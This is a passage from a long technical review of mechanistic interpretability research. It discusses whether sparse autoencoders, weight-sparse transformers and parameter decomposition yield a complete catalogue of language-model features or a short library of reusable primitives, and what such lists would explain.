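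Leask and colleagues tell these apart with a method they call stitching. They copied latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The reconstruction error should fall if a latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks, and rise if the smaller SAE already has that information, because the new latent adds it a second time.

In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size, and adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.7 to 3.3, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, and in this respect a larger one does get closer to the model's real parts. But other latents in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one,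 as a latent for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents have parts by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE was trained to rebuild each direction from a dictionary of 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four at a time. The direction for Albert Einstein split into meta-latents that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The one for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

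The second SAE captured only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein's direction lies outside these parts. The parts may not be basic either, since they come from another SAE with the same bias towards few active entries. Even if a direction has parts, it can still be a unit that the model uses. GPT-2 may have learned a step that responds specifically to Einstein, and decomposing his direction could not reveal that step.

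Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They concluded that SAEs don't, but were uncertain whether such units exist.

### The same data with a different seed

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, but the random seed that sets an SAE's starting weights is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, each time making the pairs as similar as possible overall. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with about 33,000 latents each for a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of them. Two with about 131,000 latents each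 for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents made sense, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An SAE without that latent isn't obviously worse, but two researchers who each trained one SAE would compile different lists of latents.

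Larger dictionaries also overlapped less than smaller ones, though you'd expect them to overlap more if they were converging on a fixed list. Longer training increased the overlap, and SAEs with a penalty on total activity overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement on GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries of the older type, so the 30% figure applies to one design at one size.

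A later study makes the disagreement look less serious. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a close match. On average, about 75% did. Many latents recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

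Removing the recurring latents from the reconstruction greatly increased the error and made GPT-2's predictions worse. Removing four times as many unstable latents, to compensate for their being active less often, had little effect. These mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. This is reassuring about the common features, but any rare feature will have a small average effect, even if it matters a great deal on the few inputs where it is active.

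Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs, taken together, covered much the same part of activation space. Two people can describe every point on a sheet of paper using different axes. Similarly, if the model uses a whole plane to represent something, no single pair of axes is correct, and each SAE may learn a different pair. However, the shared region is large. By one measure, the unstable latents effectively used about 60–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Finding the same region in every SAE is therefore much less informative than finding the same features.

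All these percentages depend on a rule for deciding when two latents are the same. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare latents by their decoder directions, by the inputs that activate them and by their effects on the model's output. They prove that the first two comparisons can give opposite results, even when both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction but never be active together, or have directions at right angles but always be active together.

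Suvorikova and colleagues propose measuring how closely the latents of two SAEs match, instead of just deciding whether they match. Each latent gets a weight based on its average squared activation. The method distributes this weight among the latents of the other SAE, favouring those that are active on the same inputs. In one comparison, on a tiny model trained on children's stories, each SAE had a latent that responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". About 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second's weight. A yes-or-no rule would hide that difference. The researchers acknowledge that even a high fraction doesn't establish that two latents have the same meaning or the same effect on the model.

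### Good scores for random networks

Most researchers check an SAE with quality scores rather than by training 96 of them. Many of these scores measure how easily the latents can be explained. A language model reads examples that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A model then uses the description to predict where else the latent is active, and the latent scores well if the predictions are accurate.

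In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested these scores on models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, particularly with the larger models, the explanation scores were close to those for the trained models. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The explanation scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, so that repeats of the same token no longer shared one.

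A likely reason is that text itself has a lot of structure. A random network still preserves information about the current input word, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word that is easy to describe accurately.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract properties. In random models, latents at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs had captured something that the trained models had learned, but the standard scores didn't reflect it.

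Korznikov and others trained SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on several evaluations, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026). A higher score for a larger dictionary is therefore poor evidence that it is closer to the model's own features.

### Dictionaries with levels

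If the loss causes absorption, a different loss might prevent it. Bussmann and others (2025) designed Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries that must each reconstruct the activation on their own. Suppose the smallest dictionary has a latent for "starts with S" but not one for "snake", which appears only in a larger dictionary. The smallest dictionary must still reconstruct the activation for "snake", so its error increases if the "starts with S" latent doesn't activate there.

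Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, add explicit links between latents. A latent can have a parent, and it is active only when its parent is:

f*ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) if the parent of i is active, and 0 otherwise.

This rules out absorption between any latent and its assigned parent. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the general latents must first reconstruct the activation without the more specific ones. During training, the method reassigns latents that have stopped firing to parents where reconstruction needs more improvement.

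Cao and colleagues compared the Matryoshka SAE and the Tree SAE on GPT-2 small, with about 24,000 latents each. Both had less splitting and absorption than a TopK SAE, and fewer latents that combined separate features. The Tree SAE also rebuilt activations more accurately than the Matryoshka SAE and contained many more genuine parent-child pairs.

Genuine parent-child pairs are hard to identify. Earlier researchers treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. By that test, a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because it was faintly active on those words too. Another latent had no clear meaning but counted as the parent of many unrelated latents because it was active on 20% of all tokens. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to be similar to the direction of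 the child's concept, which they estimate with a probe.

Some pairs in Tree SAEs still fail this test, and more of the latents never fire than in other designs. A tree also suits some features better than others, because each feature can have only one parent. "Snake" fits under "starts with S", but "blue square" belongs equally under "blue" and "square". Both designs recover general latents that an ordinary SAE would lose, but researchers set the number of levels in advance, so the designs don't determine how many levels a model really has.

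### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that ordinary SAEs may work if they are big enough and allow enough latents to be active. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions, called atoms, from a fixed list. They prove that, if the inputs are varied enough, this list is the only efficient one. Any other dictionary that describes every activation exactly needs at least K latents for some inputs, and one with fewer entries than the true list needs at least 2K for some inputs.

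The nine coloured shapes need only one latent per input instead of two, but they aren't a counterexample, because the inputs aren't varied enough for the theorem to apply. Colour and shape always have the same strength, and two colours never occur together. Suppose their strengths can differ, and one input is 1.2 × blue + 0.8 × square. The blue-square latent's closest reconstruction is 1 × blue + 1 × square, which leaves a squared error of 0.08. Compared with separate latents for colour and shape, it reduces the total activation by about 0.59, so it has the lower loss only if λ is above roughly 0.14. Whether an SAE should list combinations therefore depends on how much the inputs vary and how strong the penalty is.

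Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a well-trained SAE of this kind will still find the most common atoms, and will find more as it grows. This implies that a general latent that disappears through absorption as the dictionary grows should return once the dictionary is large enough.

They tested their theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some general latents disappeared and then returned as the SAEs got larger. The table shows, for SAEs of three sizes, how often the latent for the prefix "a" was active on four groups of examples.

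| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own latents, which had taken over most of those examples. The largest SAE had both the general latent and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed as many active latents in the smaller SAEs as in the largest. This makes sense because merging "a" with "ab" has no benefit if both can be active.

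These results are the best evidence so far that larger dictionaries can approach something fixed. But they come only from embedding models, and the layers of a model that generates text may behave differently. They also mostly concern common features. The persistent 70% is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so it is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's finding that most of a large dictionary changes with the seed. Peng and colleagues also use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms when they break down the latents of smaller SAEs, and some of those stand-ins might split in a larger SAE.

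### Does splitting rule out basic units?

Splitting would be strong evidence against basic units if SAEs reliably found such units wherever they existed. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested whether they do, using artificial data whose true features were known. The data combined 256 feature directions in a 64-dimensional space, and the average number active at once ranged up to about eight. In some versions, certain features occurred only alongside a parent feature.

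None of the 200 SAEs recovered the full list. They rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but for a typical feature the most similar latent had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7. The share of latents active at once was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. Doubling the training time in one setting barely helped, and none of another 3,300 runs with a more common training method recovered the full list.

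The SAEs didn't merge pairs of features either, even where merging should have lowered the loss. So the arithmetic of the coloured shapes shows which dictionary has the lower loss, but training may not find that dictionary. Plascencia used the older penalty and a hard setting, and SAEs have found the true features in easier settings. But these runs show that an SAE can reconstruct activations very well and still miss basic units that certainly exist.

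Splitting therefore shows that SAEs don't reliably find basic units, but not whether models have them. A better reason to doubt that they do is that some features don't seem to be separate directions. For example, Llama-3.1-70B represents text lengths along a curve. An SAE could divide that curve among five latents or fifty, and neither number would be more correct. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary atoms can produce such shapes if they tend to be active together, and they recovered a shape of this kind for dates from a small set of latents.

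The catalogue view is reasonably well supported for common features. A latent that recurs across seeds and dictionary sizes is a good candidate for a real part of the model, and researchers can test it further by ablation or patching. There is much less evidence that larger dictionaries get closer to a model's rare features, which a list meant to reveal unexpected dangers would need to include.

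## How long is the full list, and how much would a short library cover?

Rare features are a problem for the catalogue view partly because there may be so many of them. Nobody knows how many features a large language model has, and because of superposition, we can't infer the number from the width of its layers. Researchers have instead tried to list the features and see how many they can find.

### A dictionary of 34 million latents

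In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. Their three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and on average, fewer than 300 latents in each were active on a given token. Some latents were very specific, such as one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

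Many of the latents were dead, which the researchers defined as not responding to any of 10 million sampled tokens. About 2% of the smallest dictionary was dead, 35% of the middle one and 65% of the largest, which leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents. Templeton and colleagues thought that better training might reduce the number of dead latents.

Twelve million isn't an estimate of how many features Claude had, because feature splitting inflates the count and concepts without a latent are missing from it. A useful latent for something that comes up once in 100 million tokens would probably also be counted as dead.

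Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that Templeton's team found an SAE is more likely to learn a concept the more often it occurs. A larger dictionary therefore adds rarer concepts to the list, and most of the concepts still missing are even rarer.

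There were other reasons to doubt that the list was complete. The SAEs covered a single point halfway through the model, and Templeton and colleagues were concerned that some features might be spread over several layers. They also had no accepted way to judge a dictionary, so they used the training loss, with little confidence that it was the best choice. A falling loss can show that a dictionary is improving, but not how many features are still missing.

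### What the dictionaries leave out

The reconstructions of Claude's activations explained at least 65% of their variance, so up to 35% was missing. Engels and colleagues examined this missing part in SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They divided an SAE's error into two parts:

x − x̂ = Bx + r,

where B is the matrix that best predicts the error from the activation x. The remainder, r, is whatever no such matrix can predict.

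The predictable part, Bx, accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. It shrank as dictionaries grew, so it probably includes features that the smaller SAEs hadn't learned. The remainder, by contrast, made up about the same share of the activation in the middle layers of Gemma 2 regardless of dictionary size, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. If that pattern continues, no dictionary of this kind will explain the whole activation, however many latents it has.

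A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error slightly but left r almost unchanged. Leaving out the remainder raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to the remainder's size, so it isn't harmless noise. But in a few other layers r shrank somewhat as the dictionary grew, so some of the remainder may come from the SAEs and not from anything unusual in the model. The remainder could also contain features that aren't single directions.

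Explained variance is a poor guide to how much of a model's ability survives the reconstruction. A more demanding measure is how much training compute the original model would have needed to predict text equally well. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found only one earlier result on this measure. OpenAI researchers had replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, and the altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

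### Skills in order of use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered another way to think about the length of the list. To explain why a language model's loss falls so steadily as the model grows, they proposed that models learn separate skills, called quanta, and that larger models learn more of them. A quantum can be a single fact or a whole algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't.

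In their theory, models learn the most-used skills first, and use follows a power law. The k-th most-used skill matters for a fraction p_k of all predictions:

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where ζ(α+1) is the number that makes the fractions add up to 1. The smaller α is, the more of the total use comes from rare skills.

Suppose the average loss on a prediction is b if the model lacks the skill it needs and a if the model has it. After the model has learned the n most-used skills, its average loss is

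L_n = a + (b − a)(p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …).

When n is large, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve for p_k beyond n. The area under k^−(α+1) beyond n is n^−α / α, so

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

The loss above the floor a therefore falls as n^−α. Halving it takes 2^(1/α) times as many skills, which is 4 times as many if α is 0.5 and about 5,800 times if α is 0.08.

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the loss should fall as models grow, with the same exponent α. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on the six smallest of seven Pythia models (the seventh didn't fit the trend), and an earlier study of other language models found 0.076. Halving the remaining loss would take about 4,200 times as many skills with the first exponent and about 9,100 times as many with the second.

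They also looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model had predicted correctly and confidently, and calculated each one's gradient, which describes how changing each weight would change the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, assuming that the model had used similar mechanisms to predict them. Many groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continued numbered sequences.

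If the theory is right, the sizes of these groups should follow the power law too. On a logarithmic plot of size against rank, the expected slope was about −1.08 and the measured slope was −1.24. Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. But a slope of −1.24 would mean α is 0.24, which implies a much shorter list. The table uses the formula above to compare the three values of α.

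| α | Increase in skills needed to halve the remaining loss | Predictions covered by the top 1,000 skills | Predictions covered by the top 1,000,000 skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 98% | 99.9% |
| 0.24 | 18 times | 83% | 97% |
| 0.08 | 5,800 times | 45% | 68% |

With an exponent of 0.5, a short list would be nearly enough, but with an exponent of 0.08, a list of a million skills would still leave out what the model needs for about a third of its predictions. The grouping experiment is too imprecise to show which exponent is right, so the argument for a very long list depends on the scaling exponent and on the theory that connects it to skills.

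That theory has some support. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. But in language models, the loss on most tokens improves gradually across several model sizes, which fits the theory only if those predictions depend on many skills at once. The researchers say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete units. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training time.

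Michaud and colleagues write that if the hypothesis is correct, understanding a network "reduces to enumerating its quanta". This is a version of the catalogue view in which the entries are skills instead of features. Their calculation treats the skills as independent, though they acknowledge that some may depend on others.

### Fifty primitives and ten thousand behaviours

Someone who holds the primitives view can reply that thousands of skills may be different combinations of a few primitives. Suppose, for example, that a model has 10,000 behaviours of 100 steps each. Listing every step of every behaviour would take 1,000,000 entries.

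Now suppose that each behaviour is a sequence of five primitives from a library of 50, and that each primitive takes 20 steps. Describing the library takes 50 × 20 = 1,000 entries. Each behaviour then needs five more entries, one for each primitive it calls, which adds 50,000 for all the behaviours together. The whole description has 51,000 entries, about a twentieth of the original length.

The reply is right that reuse can make a description much shorter, but 98% of the shorter description is the list of uses. A library of 50 primitives allows 50⁵, or 312.5 million, different sequences of five, and the library alone doesn't show which 10,000 of them the model has learned.

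The example also favours the primitives view by assuming that the library covers every step. If each behaviour needed ten extra steps of its own, those steps would add 100,000 entries and nearly triple the total. Stored facts don't compress well either, so 200 capital cities would need 200 entries.

The library is still the best place to start. Each primitive takes 20 entries to describe and appears in 1,000 calls on average, so a researcher who works one out learns something about many behaviours.

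### Networks with few connections

To get a complete description of a real mechanism, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models that were easier to describe (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Neurons in ordinary, dense models spread a concept over many others, which is hard to do with so few connections.

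Researchers at OpenAI trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tests, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each test, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with the rest of the model fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

In one test, the model had to choose between a single and a double quotation mark to close quoted text. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes, such as neurons and single channels of an attention head, and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the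 text. This circuit completely explains the behaviour on the test, down to individual weights.

This circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. A complete catalogue of these parts would also have to explain the other 32.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the sparse model and in dense models of similar ability. They also made the sparse model close too many brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment.

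These circuits are about as well understood as any in a language model, but a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense one, both to train and to run. If the total number of weights is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a fully understood frontier model.

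They suggest two ways around this. One is to build sparse models up to about GPT-3's ability and look for circuit motifs that larger dense models might share, using complete descriptions of small models to build a library for large ones. The other is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to use the other mark.

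*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have understandable individual roles, far more than in dense models. This makes a weight-by-weight catalogue of a sparse model conceivable, although it would be very long.

### Taking the weights apart

Parameter decomposition aims at a similar result for models that already exist. SAEs break down activations, which are the results of a computation, whereas this method breaks down the weights that perform it. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

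W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ.

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, v, and writes one direction, u, to its output. Δ is a small leftover. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the compute the approach needs and made it more reliable, but still tested it on small artificial models. The 2026 paper applied an improved method to an entire small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters.

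The method looks for pieces such that the model needs only a few of them on any input. The rest must be removable in any combination, wholly or partly, without much effect on the output. During training, a program searches for the combination whose removal does the most damage. The removability rule prevents the method from creating a special piece for every input. Such pieces would work if only the right one were active, but they would interfere with one another if others were left in.

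Bushnaq and colleagues allowed up to 38,912 pieces, and the method used 9,972, with an average of 205 per token. In a separate test, they varied the number of pieces available from half this limit to four times as many, and the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Dictionaries of the usual kind, by contrast, filled up even when they were made larger. This is some of the best evidence that a model can have a parts list of definite length, although the penalties used in training probably also affect the number.

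However, the full list is about as large as the part of the network it describes. Each piece contains between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million weights. The description is much shorter for an individual token, where 205 pieces amount to only 1–3% of the size of those weights. The researchers left out the table of token vectors, which holds more than half of the model's parameters.

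The model also loses some ability. With every piece included, it predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training compute. With only the pieces that the method marked as necessary, that figure fell to between 8% and 12%, depending on the cutoff. It was 27% when the researchers left in random amounts of the other pieces, so the supposedly unnecessary pieces must still do something useful. These figures look good beside the 10% for GPT-4, which came from replacing just one layer, but the two models are too different to compare closely.

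The decomposition also only partly meets the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable. Removing damaging combinations found by a brief search changed the model's predictions moderately, but a search 16 times as long found combinations whose removal wrecked them. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every possible attack, because even a good one might fail on rare combinations that nobody would ever use, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

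That uncertainty affects how long an explanation needs to be. In one example, the model reads an opening angle bracket, the letter u, a comma and the letter v, and predicts a closing bracket. Fourteen pieces are enough to make this prediction if the researchers remove all the others, but the explanation fails if an adversary chooses which of the others to put back. An explanation built to withstand an adversary needed 162 pieces when the model made the same prediction directly after the u.

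The decomposition also revealed what looks like a primitive. Two pieces in the second layer, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, together make several attention heads attend to recent tokens. Removing one of them greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other pieces of the same matrix had little effect. A catalogue of these pieces lists the operation once, instead of repeating it for each head that uses it.

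Most of the work of explaining the model remains. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which pieces influence which others on a given input, but their diagrams don't show what a later piece computes from the earlier ones. That depends on how the pieces interact inside the MLP neurons, and the researchers have only begun to study those interactions.

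## Would a full list or a short library explain how a model works?

Suppose one team has listed and accurately labeled every feature in a large model, and another has built a library of every computation the model reuses. Either team might still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer.

### What a label leaves out

Lewis Smith argues that a list of labelled features would leave much of a model unexplained. Suppose someone asks how a model recognises Arabic, and a researcher replies that it has an Arabic feature. That partly describes how the model stores the result, but doesn't explain how the model gets it. The feature might respond to any letter of the Arabic alphabet, or it might depend on Arabic grammar. Both versions would be active on an Arabic newspaper and would probably get the same label. Only the first would be active on a Persian newspaper, which uses nearly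 the same alphabet.

Other parts may have no label of the usual kind. A program that repeats a step ten times often keeps a counter. A value of 7 means that the step has run seven times, and it needn't correspond to anything in the program's input or output. A latent with a similar role might be active on texts with nothing obvious in common, and a researcher who looked only at those texts would probably call it meaningless. Smith would be surprised if models had no such internal variables.

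Smith found a milder version of the problem in small Pythia models while studying sentences with relative clauses. Some latents seemed to encode whether a noun was singular or plural. But across a whole dataset, many of these latents were most active on something more specific, so a label based on those examples would have missed their role in the sentence. Smith concludes, borrowing from Wittgenstein, that a feature's meaning is its use in the network, and that this use may vary with context.

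Smith works on SAEs and thinks there is good evidence that models represent many properties as directions. He disputes the stronger idea that a large enough list would completely describe a model. That idea also assumes that a model explicitly represents everything it acts on.

### Adding use to the catalogue

Someone who holds the catalogue view can reply that each entry should also record what the latent does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show how to get part of this information from the weights alone, without running any text. If latent i has encoder weights eᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, Eₜ is the model's input vector for token t, and Uₜ is the vector the model uses to calculate that token's logit, then

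input score = eᵢ · Eₜ, output score = N(dᵢ) · Uₜ,

where N rescales a vector as the model does before its next step. A high input score means that the token tends to activate the latent, and a high output score means that the latent makes the token more likely.

For each attention head in the next layer, they also calculate

sᵢⱼ = (Q N(dᵢ)) · (K N(dⱼ)) / √m,

where m is the length of the head's query and key vectors. If latent i is active at one position and latent j at an earlier one, a high score means that the head tends to attend from the first position to the second.

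Liu and Deng then counted the latents that promote a coherent group of tokens. A latent passed if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents passed in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose from almost zero in the early layers to over 50% in the last, but many early-layer latents passed a similar test for input tokens.

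These rates are useful mainly for comparing layers. They don't measure how many latents are meaningful, because Liu and Deng set each of the three cutoffs at the median of one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's latents therefore pass each test, and if the tests were independent, 12.5% would pass all three.

The results on attention are a more direct answer to Smith. Some latents focus a head's attention on a handful of others. Ablating one of these changed attention at that position far more than ablating a comparison latent of similar size, with a median ratio between 43 and 2,161 across the tests. In both Gemma models, latents that failed the test for coherent tokens generally played a larger part in attention than those that passed. So a latent that looks meaningless from its text examples can still have an identifiable function.

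But these entries record only a latent's direct effects on the output and on the next layer's attention. They leave out the MLP layers and any effect that takes several steps, and they don't explain why the model needs to attend from one latent to another. They could also get very long, since a dictionary of a million latents would produce a trillion scores sᵢⱼ for every head.

A stricter rule for what belongs in the catalogue would shorten it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and patching must be able to make the model treat an input that lacks the property as if it had it. Llama-3.1-8B's circle of months meets the first condition,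 but apparently not the second when the task is addition.

### A chip with a complete wiring diagram

Even a complete record of parts and connections may not explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, as if it were a brain. Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and mapped all 3,510 of its transistors, which act as tiny switches. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip, so Jonas and Kording could record or remove any transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

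They removed the transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered to some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but a careless researcher might have concluded from these results that some were specific to Donkey Kong. Recording activity was also misleading, because a few transistors closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen although they had no direct role in setting it.

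A search for recurring patterns did little better. In earlier work, Jonas and Kording had used an algorithm to look for motifs in part of the wiring diagram and to sort the transistors by their connections. The algorithm found real regularities, including a group of transistors that store the chip's state, but the two concluded that such results were far from an understanding of the processor. This also counts against the primitives view, at least if researchers hope to find primitives only by looking for repeated structure.

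The explanation they wanted is one that engineering students learn. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then executes it, for example by adding two stored numbers in its arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This explanation describes a small set of reusable operations at several levels, which fits the primitives view. But the same description applies to all three games. To explain why a barrel in Donkey Kong rolls left, you also need the game's program, which is stored outside the processor. A neural network has no such division, because its weights hold both the operations and the content.

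Jonas and Kording acknowledge that their tests were limited, since the chip started games but never played them. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can make a language model do this, as they did when they used repeated random tokens to isolate induction. The experiments also required the complete map of the chip, because the simulation could not have been built without it.

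### What a library leaves out

The library has its own version of the Arabic problem. A language model labelled the clusters of activations in Phi-4's written reasoning, and it labelled one of them as choosing the nearest neighbour. If someone asks how Phi-4 picks the nearest city, it doesn't help much to say that it runs its nearest-neighbour primitive. Injecting the cluster's vector changed the routes Phi-4 wrote, so the vector does affect its output, but this doesn't show how Phi-4 finds the nearest city. The entry for induction heads is much better, because it specifies what the model matches, what it copies and which earlier head supplies the information.

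Stored facts are a different problem, because a model can't generate them from a general rule and has to learn them one by one. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil, are often held by children and clowns, and are red in a famous song. A defender of the primitives view can reply that you can understand how a phone book works without memorising the numbers. That is a good answer if the question is how the model recalls facts. But when the model gives the wrong date for a particular battle, the explanation may be a single wrong entry, which the library doesn't contain.

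General rules also miss exceptions. According to Lillicrap and Kording, three rules are enough to never lose at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Playing Go well takes so many rules that nobody knows the number, and the rules left out of any short list still matter a great deal. A short list of rules for ordinary language would probably also leave out much that matters.

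One reply is that exceptions are easier to find once there is a rule to compare them with. For example, the simple rule for induction heads didn't fully describe them even in a two-layer model, which led to a better rule that also allowed longer matches. But a rare exception, like a rare feature, may hardly affect an average.

Another reply is that physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording answer that the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and shaped by the animal's whole life. A trained network is more like the brain in this respect.

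### Deriving and tracing

Philosophers of science have similarly disagreed about what an explanation is. In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deriving it from premises that include a law of nature. Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, reviews the standard objections. You can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the sun's position and the laws of light. You can also derive the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. In another example, a magician casts a spell on some salt. All such "hexed" salt dissolves in water, so you can derive that this sample will dissolve, but the spell is irrelevant to why it dissolves.

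Interpretability has both problems. A researcher might correctly infer from a model's answer "Austin" that its features for Texas were active, but the answer doesn't explain why they were active. A circuit that includes a useless attention head may still predict the right output.

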